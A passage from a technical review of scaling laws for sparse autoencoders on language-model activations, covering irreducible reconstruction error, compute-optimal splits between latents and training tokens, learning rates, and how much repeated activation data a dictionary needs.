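$$E(n)=0.186+2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

When Engels and colleagues added $Mx$ to the reconstruction, the remaining error was about 0.122 at every dictionary size. Combining the two fits divides the error into parts.

| Latents | Total error | Linear error that falls with $n$ | Linear error that stays | Nonlinear error |
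|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.122 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 |

A larger dictionary reduces only the linear error, whose share of the total drops from 61% to 44%. The nonlinear error makes up about two-thirds of the level where the fitted error flattens out. The nonlinear error on individual tokens also hardly changes with dictionary size, and large dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

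Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating when they assume the nonlinear error stays constant at unlimited dictionary size. They observed a constant error at one middle layer in each Gemma model. At the four other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as $n$ grew, although they had few dictionaries to compare.

The Gemma floor of 0.186 is very close to the 0.189 that the GPT-4 law gives at $k=60$, but this may well be a coincidence. The width exponents differ (0.317 and 0.189), and choosing the active latents differently changes the Gemma floor considerably, as described below.

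### Whether the two parts differ in kind

A matrix can be used to split any error vector into a linear and a nonlinear part, so the split matters only if the two parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues first tested whether the squared length of each part is a linear function of the activation, as it would be if the part were a sum of separate concepts. Suppose the concept directions $y_i$ are orthogonal and have unit length, and each concept $i$ is either absent or present with fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the concepts present, which equals the activation's dot product with the fixed vector $\sum_i s_i y_i$. Real directions overlap and real strengths vary, so the relation is only approximate. The linear fit was nearly perfect for whole activations, and notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests that the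 nonlinear error contains fewer concepts that still lack a latent.

New dictionaries were then trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. A language model also wrote descriptions of the latents and used them to predict where the latents would activate, and it scored about five percentage points higher for linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest, and a sparse dictionary could still explain 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error.

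The nonlinear error also affects the subject model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction improved next-token prediction roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Candidate causes

Dense activity is the natural candidate for the linear error that remains. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sparse sum of concepts plus a dense component that doesn't fit in a few directions, which could be noise or something the subject model represents in another way. To check that their method can detect such a component, they used an existing dictionary's reconstructions as artificial activations, because they knew every latent in them. They deleted latents to imitate smaller dictionaries and added noise either to the artificial activations or to their reconstructions. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations,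 and the nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions. The cross-correlations were 0.14 or less.

But the check failed on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions. Even with no added noise, the part of the error that should have been constant changed with the number of deleted directions. The 0.064 in the table is therefore an estimate that depends on real concepts being arranged much like the latents of a trained dictionary.

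Concepts too rare to have a latent would also leave linear error, and a long tail of them could make the error appear to level off while it is still falling slowly. If the concept ranked $i$ contributes variance in proportion to $i^{-1.1}$, and a dictionary learns the first $n$ concepts, the missing variance is roughly proportional to $n^{-0.1}$, so it falls by only 7% each time $n$ doubles. To test whether general dictionaries neglect such concepts, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained dictionaries on medical text alone, using the same two Gemma models and the same numbers of latents as the public dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more variance, and a linear map could predict less of their error.

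This is good evidence that unlearned concepts account for part of the error in general dictionaries. It is weaker evidence about the floor, because it concerns the error at a given size and not the limit as $n$ grows. Medical exam questions also vary less than general text, so part of the gain may be unrelated to rare concepts.

The encoder is a third possible cause. It scores all latents in a single pass and may select the wrong ones even when the dictionary contains the right directions. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds the set of active latents step by step for each token. They kept the directions and the allowed number of active latents fixed. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error fell only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117. They suspect that the search mainly corrects simple linear errors, such as activation values that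 are too small.

With better inference, the fitted curve became $0.136+2.342\,n^{-0.272}$, which has a floor more than a quarter lower than before. The exponent also changed, and the earlier example shows that a small change in the errors can easily shift both. The nonlinear error stayed nearly constant, which is firmer evidence than the lower floor and suggests that most of this error comes from the learned directions or from the limit on active latents. However, a step-by-step search can still miss the best set of latents, and a dictionary trained with a stronger encoder might learn different directions.

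Some of the nonlinear error can be traced to a source inside the subject model. Engels and colleagues linearly predicted between 4% and 14% of it from the reconstructions of earlier components, such as the preceding attention and MLP sublayers.

Curved structures could also cause error that falls only slowly as latents are added, because a few straight directions fit a curved surface only locally. Zaher and colleagues trained dictionaries on 150 synthetic surfaces and found that curvature was the best predictor of the error left at the largest size, 4,096 latents. The dictionaries reconstructed the exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly.

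## How should compute be divided between latents and training tokens?

The joint law for GPT-4 describes dictionaries trained to convergence, however much compute that takes. Because training compute is roughly proportional to latents times tokens, a fixed compute budget allows either a wide dictionary trained on fewer tokens or a narrow one trained on more. Too few latents leave some concepts without a direction, but adding latents reduces the number of training tokens, and the directions are learned badly if that number is too low.

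### Anthropic's two sweeps

Anthropic studied this trade-off twice in 2024. In April, *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of short research notes, described a sweep over the number of latents and the number of training steps, using residual stream activations after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. The sweep kept the learning rate, batch size and optimisation method fixed. In May, Templeton and colleagues did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and used the results to choose how long to train their largest dictionary.

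Both sweeps looked for the lowest value of the training loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+5\sum_i z_i\,\lVert w_i\rVert\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The penalty includes the length of $w_i$ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking an activation and lengthening its direction to match.

The penalty makes up a large part of this loss. For Anthropic's dictionary of 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer model, the L1 sum averaged 19.1 per token, so the penalty term was about 96, and the normalised error was 0.163. Anthropic scales the model's activations so that their squared length is about equal to their number of dimensions. In a residual stream of 600 dimensions, the reconstruction term would therefore be about 98, roughly equal to the penalty. A lower loss can mean better reconstruction, smaller latent activations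 or both.

Losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, so every run in a sweep has to use the same coefficient. Anthropic found qualitatively similar results with other coefficients and with L0 in place of L1.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found the numbers of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget. They trained on each activation only once, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data. This lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. The best numbers of latents and steps both grew approximately as power laws. The number of latents grew somewhat faster, though Templeton and colleagues warn that this could change at higher budgets.

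Anthropic described these trends without giving exponents, so nobody can use the trends to calculate a split for another model. It expected the details to vary with the subject model, layer and optimisation settings, but expected many of the qualitative trends to apply broadly.

### Deriving the split

Power laws for the best split follow from a simple assumption about the loss. Suppose that

$$L(n,T)=P\,n^{-u}+Q\,T^{-v}+E,$$

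where $n$ is the number of latents and $T$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss from having too few latents, the second is the loss from training on too few tokens, and $E$ is the floor. If we choose units in which $nT=C$, we can replace $T$ with $C/n$:

$$L=P\,n^{-u}+Q\,C^{-v}n^{v}+E.$$

As $n$ grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to $n$ is zero, which gives

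$$u\,P\,n^{-u}=v\,Q\,T^{-v}.$$

At this point, 1% more latents and 1% more tokens would reduce the loss by the same amount. Solving for $n$ and then for $T$ gives

$$n^*=\Big(\frac{uP}{vQ}\Big)^{\frac{1}{u+v}}C^{\frac{v}{u+v}},\qquad T^*=\Big(\frac{vQ}{uP}\Big)^{\frac{1}{u+v}}C^{\frac{u}{u+v}}.$$

Putting these back into the loss makes both terms proportional to the same power of compute, so

$$L^*-E\;\propto\;C^{-\frac{uv}{u+v}}.$$

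The compute exponent is smaller than both $u$ and $v$ because each increase in compute must be split between latents and tokens. If $u=v$, the compute exponent is half their common value.

For example, if $u=0.16$ and $v=0.24$, the best number of latents grows as $C^{0.6}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.4}$. Ten times the compute allows 4.0 times as many latents and 2.5 times as many tokens, and reduces the removable loss by 20%.

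Under this assumption, Anthropic's finding that the number of latents grows faster than the number of training tokens means that $v$ is larger than $u$, so the loss from short training falls faster with more tokens than the loss from a small dictionary falls with more latents. Because extra tokens are so effective, a modest increase keeps their term in balance with the other one, and most of the budget can go to latents even though they have the smaller exponent.

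*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) derives the same exponents for language models, with parameters in place of latents and training compute of $6ND$. It also finds that setting many of a model's weights to zero changes the constants in front of the power laws but not the exponents. Similarly, if software cuts the compute per token to one-sixth at every dictionary size, the effect is the same as a budget six times as large, and the best $n$ and $T$ still grow with the same powers of compute.

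### How much the split matters

The loss changes little near the best split. In the example with $u=0.16$ and $v=0.24$, doubling the number of latents and halving the number of tokens from the best split raises the removable loss 0.9% above its minimum. Using four times the latents and a quarter of the tokens raises it 3.9% above the minimum.

Anthropic saw something similar in practice. In some cases, training half as many latents for twice as long, which uses the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%. A researcher who wants to examine few latents per token would prefer the smaller dictionary, even though the training loss is nearly the same for both.

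A flat minimum is also hard to locate. Noise of 1% in the loss can move the apparent best $n$ by a factor of two or more, so the growth rate of the best $n$ is much less certain than that of the loss. "Somewhat faster" is therefore fairly weak evidence that $v$ exceeds $u$.

### The cost of producing activations

The rule $nT=C$ leaves out the compute needed to run the subject model, which depends on the number of tokens but not on the number of latents. For a small dictionary, this can be most of the total compute. Gao and colleagues took activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight, so computing the first eight layers takes about 113 million operations per token. With efficient software, training the autoencoder takes about $2nd$ operations per token, which equals the compute for those eight layers at about 74,000 latents.

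Below that size, doubling the dictionary raises total compute by less than half, so the best split has more latents than the formula gives. The crossover dictionary size is roughly the number of weights the subject model uses up to the chosen layer, divided by the activation dimension, so it is much larger for a large model. Storing activations and training on them repeatedly avoids most of the compute spent running the subject model, and *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* found that this reuse preserves quality once the stored set is diverse enough.

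### The compute law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues measured the compute-optimal error for GPT-4 and fitted

$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}.$$

Here $L$ is the normalised error, without a sparsity penalty, and $C$ is training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The runs range from roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of that amount.

| Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining | Removable error | Total error |
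|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.319 | 0.409 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.263 | 0.353 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.217 | 0.307 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.179 | 0.269 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.147 | 0.237 |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the removable error by 18% and the total error by 12 to 14%. Halving the removable error takes about 3,800 times the compute. The smallest dictionaries do not follow this trend.

The constant 0.056 is the removable error at $C=1$, where training the dictionary would take as much compute as training GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, so the constant cannot be recalculated for compute measured in operations, but the exponent is the same in any unit.

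Neither the plot nor its caption gives the number of active latents $k$, but it was probably at least 128, provided that the joint law still holds far beyond the sizes it was fitted to. For a converged dictionary of 10 million latents, about the largest size in the plot, the joint law predicts an error of 0.307 at $k=32$ and 0.238 at $k=128$. The compute law reaches 0.237, and a run that stops early should not beat a converged one of the same size.

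The compute law also has a floor of 0.09, whereas the joint law's floor is 0.157 even at $k=512$. At any given $k$, unlimited compute cannot reduce the error below what converged dictionaries can reach, so the two floors can't both be true limits. Each is better read as a constant that helps its curve fit over a particular range.

Because the floors differ, we also can't work out how the best $n$ grows by dividing the compute exponent by the width exponent. An exponent describes only the error above its floor, so the two exponents refer to different quantities. In the derivation above, the compute exponent equals $u$ times the exponent with which the best $n$ grows, so dividing 0.084 by the width exponent of 0.163 at $k=32$ would wrongly suggest that $n$ grows as $C^{0.52}$.

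O'Neill and colleagues report compute exponents of 0.11 to 0.16 for text embeddings, but they trained every dictionary for the same number of steps, so compute grew only with the number of latents. Their compute exponents therefore mostly duplicate their width exponents and can't be used to find the best split between latents and training tokens.

### Tokens to convergence

Gao and colleagues also measured how many tokens a dictionary needs before its error stops improving. This number grew approximately as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Compute is proportional to $nT$, so the compute needed for convergence grows approximately as $n^{1.6}$ and $n^{1.65}$. On GPT-4, doubling the number of latents takes about 1.57 times as many tokens and 3.1 times the compute. Ten times as many latents take about 45 times the compute.

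These exponents are rough, partly because the number of tokens needed depends on the learning rate. In the sweep of up to 65,536 latents, the largest dictionaries needed 7.9 billion tokens at the lowest learning rate and 2.0 billion at the highest. A poor choice of learning rate at one end of the size range can therefore change the exponent considerably.

Even so, the law helps explain why the dictionary with 16 million latents did not converge. It is 256 times as large as one with 65,536 latents, so it should need about 37 times as many tokens. That is at least 74 billion tokens, but Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion.

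Zaher and colleagues apply the same rule to the Gemma Scope collection. Its dictionaries of up to 16,000 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 on 8 billion, and those with a million on 16 billion. If 4 billion tokens are right for 16,000 latents, the GPT-4 exponent implies about 15 billion for 131,000 latents, instead of 8 billion, and about 60 billion for a million latents, nearly four times the number used.

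The larger Gemma dictionaries are therefore probably further from convergence than the smaller ones, which flattens the error curve. Zaher and colleagues accept that their fitted exponents depend on this training schedule. But the rule comes from TopK dictionaries on GPT-4, and JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma may need a different number of tokens.

### Why tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than latents

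A TopK latent learns only from tokens on which it is active, except through the extra loss term for dead latents. With $k$ active latents per token, the average latent is active on $kT/n$ tokens during training. If $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, this average shrinks as $n^{-0.35}$, so the average latent gets 22% fewer examples each time the dictionary doubles. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must eventually break, because the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero.

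The average number of tokens that activate each latent falls slowly as the number of latents grows. With 65,536 latents, $k=32$ and 2 billion tokens, a latent is active on about a million tokens on average. With 16 million latents, the same $k$ and 37 times as many tokens, the average is about 140,000. But some latents activate far more often than others. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of activation frequency is roughly normally distributed, so many latents activate far less often than the average, and the rarest would run short of examples long before the typical latent does.

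In practice, the number of tokens must eventually grow about as fast as the number of latents, and doubling the dictionary will then take four times the compute instead of 3.1. In theory, the token exponent could stay very slightly below 1 forever, because with the starting weights that Gao and colleagues used, an infinitely wide TopK dictionary would already be optimal before training. They expect this to make no difference at realistic sizes.

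The convergence result also exposes a weakness in the simple loss formula. There, the loss from short training, $Q\,T^{-v}$, does not depend on $n$, so dictionaries of all sizes would come within a given distance of convergence after the same number of tokens. One way to repair this is to measure tokens relative to what a dictionary of that size needs:

$$L(n,T)=P\,n^{-u}+Q\Big(\frac{n^{p}}{T}\Big)^{v}+E.$$

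With $p=0.65$, this matches the GPT-4 result. The form itself is a guess and not a fitted law, but repeating the derivation with it is instructive. The best number of latents now grows as

$$n^*\propto C^{\frac{v}{u+(1+p)v}}.$$

Latents grow faster than tokens only if this exponent exceeds one half, which requires $(1-p)\,v>u$. With $p=0.65$, $v$ must be at least 2.9 times $u$. The exponent stays below $1/(1+p)$, or 0.61, however large $v$ is. If the GPT-4 value of $p$ also held for Claude 3 Sonnet, "somewhat faster" would mean an exponent between 0.50 and 0.61, and ten times the compute would allow between 3.2 and 4.0 times as many latents.

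As $p$ approaches 1, the condition $(1-p)\,v>u$ becomes impossible to meet. Once large dictionaries need tokens in proportion to their size, the best number of tokens must grow faster than the best number of latents. This would reverse Anthropic's trend, and it is a concrete reason to take seriously the warning that the trend may change at higher budgets.

*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026), a theoretical study of learning in general, points in the same direction. It derives the best division of compute between model size and data when each training example contains only a few of many possible features. The sparser the examples, the less information each one carries, and the larger the share of compute that should go to data. The paper's exponents do not carry over to dictionaries, because it assumes that compute grows as $ND\cdot\min\{N,D\}$, where $N$ is model size and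 $D$ is the amount of data, rather than as $ND$. But the reasoning fits dictionary learning well, since most latents are inactive on most tokens.

### Learning rates and other settings

The best learning rate depends on both the dictionary size and the purpose of the run. For runs to convergence, it follows the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule. Gao and colleagues found that this rate is about four times smaller than the one that gives the lowest error at a fixed compute budget. Large steps reduce the error quickly at first, but then prevent the weights from settling. The early part of a run tuned for convergence therefore differs from a run tuned for a fixed compute budget.

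Templeton and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout their main sweep. They then searched for the best rate at several compute budgets, using the best number of latents and training steps for each budget, and found that the best rate fell approximately as a power law in compute. For the larger runs, they extrapolated this trend and tried a narrow range of rates around the prediction.

The two findings are consistent. If $n$ grows as $C^{0.5}$ to $C^{0.61}$ and the best learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, then the best learning rate falls as $C^{-0.25}$ to $C^{-0.30}$. With ten times the compute, it is 44 to 50% lower.

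A fixed learning rate can also distort a sweep. A rate tuned for small dictionaries is too high for large ones and makes their losses worse than necessary, so the best $n$ appears to grow more slowly with compute than it would with well-chosen rates. Using a rate tuned for large dictionaries raises the losses of small ones instead. Anthropic acknowledged that tuning the learning rate together with the number of latents and steps might change the trends.

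Default values are useful only alongside the batch size, the number of tokens per update. In April 2024, Anthropic suggested a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, or 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens in total. By January 2025, its recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread had a default rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ and batches of 32,768 tokens, but used scaling laws to choose the learning rate and number of steps. Larger batches average out more noise and usually allow higher learning rates, which probably explains part of the increase.

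Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping, which limits the size of any single update, strongly affect the compute-optimal error. Neither has much effect on the error at convergence, as long as the other settings are right. For most runs, the team used batches of 131,072 tokens because large batches are easier to spread over many processors. At that size, a billion tokens give about 7,600 updates, compared with 244,000 at a batch size of 4,096.

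The compute law partly reflects one training recipe, and a better recipe would change its constants. The error at convergence depends more on the activations and the architecture than on the recipe.

### Whether errors at different sizes are comparable

Gao and colleagues have a more basic objection to the compute frontier, which they call "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Choosing the model with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute makes sense for language models, because people care about their predictions. With a dictionary, people care about the latents, and reconstruction is only a means of learning them. A larger dictionary can also reach a lower error merely because it offers a wider choice of latents on each token.

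The objection matters here because choosing a split means comparing errors at different $n$. Part of the error reduction from extra latents comes from this wider choice, whereas extra tokens reduce the error by improving a dictionary of fixed size. Subtracting the effect of the wider choice would move the best split towards fewer latents and longer training, but no published correction gives the size of that shift.

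Training dictionaries to convergence avoids weighing more latents against more training tokens, since it shows how good each size can become. But it doesn't help someone with a limited budget choose a size, and the final improvements can take a large part of the compute.

There is a practical case for following the frontier. Templeton and colleagues linked low loss to interpretable latents, better L0 and fewer dead or otherwise degenerate latents, although they had little confidence that their loss was the best measure. Even if it is the right measure, a moderate shift towards longer training does little harm, because the loss is flat near its minimum.

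There is some direct evidence that longer training improves the latents themselves. Gao and colleagues tested how well the single best latent could perform each of 61 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment or language of a text. In the dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, latents suited to these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, and the scores kept improving through the rest of training. A run that stopped before then would have missed most of these latents, even if its reconstruction error was good for the compute used. Gao and colleagues recommend training for a number of tokens between the compute-optimal amount and the amount needed for convergence.

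## How many distinct activations does a dictionary need to be trained on?

When a researcher stores activations and trains on them repeatedly, the number of distinct activations can be much smaller than the number of training tokens, which saves storage and computation. An activation from Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB at 16-bit precision, so 1.28 billion of them fill 9.5 TiB. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that running Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training their dictionary on the resulting activations.

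Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov measured how far repetition can replace new activations in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026).

### Varying the buffer at fixed training length

Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK dictionaries with $k=32$ on web text, using the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B. They combined four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to 128,000 latents, with three budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion training tokens. For each combination, they tried eight buffers of distinct activations, from 1/128 of the budget to all of it. Within a fixed budget, training passes over the smallest buffer 128 times and the largest once.

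Reusing a very small buffer of activations worsens reconstruction. At the 128-million-token budget, a dictionary of 16,000 latents explained 58.0% of the variance after 128 passes over 1 million activations, compared with 63.9% after a single pass over 128 million. With only 1 million distinct activations, increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to 64,000 latents did not improve the variance explained (58.7% and 58.6%).

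As the buffer grows, explained variance rises steeply and then levels off. Koriagin and colleagues count a buffer as sufficient if its explained variance is within 0.005 of the best in the series. Each range below runs from the smallest sufficient buffer they tested to the next size up.

| Latents | Buffer for 128M training tokens | Buffer for 640M | Buffer for 1.28B | Best explained variance at 1.28B | Storage saving at 1.28B |
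|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16M | 20–40M | 20–40M | 0.653 | 32–64× |
| 32,000 | 16–32M | 40–80M | 40–80M | 0.681 | 16–32× |
| 64,000 | 16–32M | 80–160M | 80–160M | 0.703 | 8–16× |
| 128,000 | 16–32M | 80–160M | 160–320M | 0.720 | 4–8× |

At the largest budget, the buffer size doubles each time the dictionary size doubles. For the three smaller dictionaries, the buffer is the same size at 640 million and 1.28 billion training tokens, so a longer run needs more passes but no more storage. The savings range from 4 to 64 times over the whole grid, or from 8 to 64 times with the smallest sufficient buffers, which Koriagin and colleagues recommend. If producing an activation takes 25 times as long as training on it, and disk reading time is ignored, eight passes make the whole job about 6 times faster and 64 passes make it about 19 times faster.

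The doubling is less exact than it looks in the table, because each tested buffer is twice the size of the previous one. If explained variance rises steadily, the true threshold for 128,000 latents lies between 80 and 160 million activations, and the one for 16,000 latents between 10 and 20 million. The required buffer size could therefore scale anywhere from $n^{0.67}$ to $n^{1.33}$. Each setting also had only one training run, so random variation could move a threshold by one buffer size.

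Growth roughly in proportion to $n$ is plausible, since every latent needs its own examples. Dalili and Mahdavi proved a lower bound for the simplest case, with independent samples and one active latent per sample. To activate each of $N$ latents at least once with probability $1-\delta$, one needs at least

$$(N-1)\ln\frac{N(1-\delta)}{\delta}$$

samples. For 131,072 latents and a probability of 95%, this is 1.9 million, and it slightly more than doubles when $N$ doubles. The measured buffer of 160 million is over 80 times larger, even though each token activates 32 latents. It gives the average latent about 39,000 distinct examples, and the recommended buffers for the other three sizes give the same number. One example per latent is clearly not enough, presumably because some latents activate far less often than the average and because it takes many examples to separate a direction from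 everything else in the activation.

### How much a repeated activation is worth

To put all 96 runs on one curve, Koriagin and colleagues converted each combination of buffer and budget into an effective number of activations, meaning the number of new activations that would be equally useful. They took the formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), for which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 language models on repeated text.

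Let $U$ be the number of distinct activations and $T$ the number of training tokens. The number of repetitions after the first pass is $R=T/U-1$. Suppose that the value of another pass decays as $e^{-r/R^*}$, where $r$ is the number of repetitions so far and $R^*$ is a constant. Adding up this value from 0 to $R$ gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=U\Big[1+R^*\big(1-e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big].$$

The 1 in the brackets represents the first pass, at full value, and the other term is the value of the repetitions. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, repeated activations are worth nearly as much as new ones, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $T$. When $R$ is much larger than $R^*$, further passes add almost nothing, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches its maximum of $U(1+R^*)$.

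Fitting a single constant for all dictionary sizes gives $R^*=13.7$, close to the value of about 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found for language models. But the fit is clearly better when $R^*$ shrinks as the dictionary grows, in proportion to $n^{-0.526}$. $R^*$ is then about 24 for 16,000 latents and 8 for 128,000, so additional passes over the same buffer stop helping sooner for the larger dictionary.

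For example, eight passes over 160 million activations give a dictionary of 128,000 latents

$$N_{\text{eff}}=160\text{M}\times\Big[1+8.05\,\big(1-e^{-7/8.05}\big)\Big]\approx 908\text{M}.$$

The run uses 1.28 billion training tokens, so it loses about 29% of their value. This hardly affects explained variance because the curve is already fairly flat at that point.

### The fitted law and the split it implies

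Koriagin and colleagues fitted

$$\text{EV}=E_\infty-A\,n^{-u}-B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-v},$$

where EV is explained variance. $E_\infty$ is the limit for unlimited latents and data, $A\,n^{-u}$ is the variance lost because the dictionary is too small, and $B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-v}$ is the variance lost because the data are too few or too repetitive. The fitted values are $E_\infty=0.760$, $A=0.328$, $u=0.486$, $B=0.440$ and $v=0.477$. They reproduce the measurements if $n$ is in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions of activations. With 128,000 latents and 1.28 billion new activations, the law gives

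$$0.760-0.031-0.015=0.714,$$

compared with a measured best of 0.720.

The law is only a rough guide to buffer size, because the typical error of the fit is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance that defines a sufficient buffer. It gives the measured range in six of the twelve combinations of size and budget, and a range one step too large in the other six. A version fitted only to the smallest and largest budgets predicted the results for the middle budget with a typical error of 0.0031.

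The exponent $u$ for Llama is about three times the width exponent of 0.163 for GPT-4 at the same $k$, but the two error curves have similar slopes. From 16,000 to 128,000 latents, the total error on Llama falls from 0.347 to 0.280, a slope of about 0.10 on logarithmic axes, compared with about 0.09 for the GPT-4 law. The Llama fit has a higher floor (0.240 instead of 0.199), so adding latents can remove less of the error, and a similar slope requires a larger exponent.

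When every activation is new, $N_{\text{eff}}=T$ and the law has the same form as the simple loss from which the optimal split was derived. Inserting the exponents gives

$$n^*\propto C^{\frac{v}{u+v}}=C^{0.495},\qquad T^*\propto C^{\frac{u}{u+v}}=C^{0.505}.$$

Latents and training tokens should therefore grow at almost the same rate. With ten times the compute, latents grow by a factor of about 3.1 and tokens by about 3.2, and the removable error falls by 43%. Anthropic found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the number of steps, but the difference between $u$ and $v$ is far too small to contradict that, especially without error bars.

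The coefficients also give an optimal ratio of about 2,000 training tokens per latent. For 1.28 billion tokens, the best dictionary would have about 640,000 latents, five times as many as the largest one in the experiment. This figure is probably too high. According to the law, going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents should raise explained variance by 0.054 at any budget, but the measured gain grew with training, from 0.034 at 128 million tokens to 0.059 at 640 million and 0.067 at 1.28 billion. Larger dictionaries evidently need longer training to benefit from their size, as they did on GPT-4.

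The learning rate may have contributed to the pattern, because all runs used the same schedule with the same peak rate, whatever their size.

### Other layers, models and kinds of text

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the buffer sweep at layers 5 and 25 of Llama-3.1 8B and near the middle of three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). Explained variance levelled off in every case, but at different values. When they kept the shape of the curve fixed and refitted only its level, the typical error was at most 0.0009.

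The activation function did not change the required buffer size either. With 32,000 latents and 640 million training tokens, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries all needed 40 million distinct activations, even though the JumpReLU dictionary had about 100 active latents per token and the other two had 32.

Under the same conditions, Python code also needed 40 million activations and mathematical text needed 80 million. With 40 million, the run on mathematical text fell 0.0065 below the best, just outside the tolerance of 0.005, so the two kinds of text may differ by much less than a factor of two. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0025 doubles the number of distinct activations needed for Python code and reduces the saving for a dictionary of 128,000 latents on web text from a factor of 8 to a factor of 4.

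All but the last of these variations used 32,000 latents. They are good evidence that the plateau is general, but they do not test whether the buffer grows in proportion to the dictionary in other models.

Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of the dictionaries through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Buffer size hardly affected the accuracy of classifiers that use a few latents. Scores for how well a written description predicts a latent's activity were high at every buffer size tested, but they came close to their best values only with buffers two to four times as large as explained variance required.

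With 32,000 and 64,000 latents, feature absorption became more common as the buffer grew, even though reconstruction improved. Absorption occurs when a concept's main latent stays inactive on some tokens where the concept is present because other latents represent it there. Absorption changed little near the recommended buffer sizes, but a buffer chosen for reconstruction may not be the best one for limiting absorption.

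### Similar error from different latents

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references trained on 500 million, across three subject models and four architectures. Reconstruction was often close to the reference with a small fraction of the data, and absorption again did not steadily improve with more data.

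They then checked whether the smaller runs had learned the same latents as the reference dictionary. They counted a latent as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions were both paired with the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK dictionaries on the Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, 2% of latents were recovered at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU dictionaries, the share rose from 28% to 47%.

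Below the threshold, the two latents in a pair can respond to quite different things. In one weakly aligned pair, the latent from the 5-million run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

Some of the mismatch has causes other than a lack of data. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learned substantially different latents, so even unlimited data might not bring recovery to 100%. Still, random starting weights alone are unlikely to explain why recovery rises steadily with more data. Someone who only needs a good reconstruction can therefore use far fewer activations than someone who wants to make claims about individual latents.

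The choice of activations matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million activations, the second method's selections had norms 29% larger than average. It gave worse reconstruction but better scores for written descriptions of latents in 79% of comparisons.

### Concepts missing from the buffer

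Repetition helps a dictionary learn the concepts in its buffer, but it cannot supply one that never occurs there. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and tokens are independent, a buffer of $U$ activations lacks it with probability

$$(1-p)^U\approx e^{-pU}.$$

| Distinct activations | $p=10^{-7}$ | $p=10^{-8}$ | $p=10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 160 million | about 0% | 20% | 85% |
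| 1.28 billion | about 0% | about 0% | 28% |

For a dictionary of 128,000 latents, training on a buffer of 160 million activations instead of 1.28 billion new ones lowers explained variance by less than 0.005. But it raises the chance that a concept occurring once in 100 million tokens is absent from the training data from almost zero to 20%. When the buffer does contain the concept, it has only about two examples on average, which is very few to learn a direction from.

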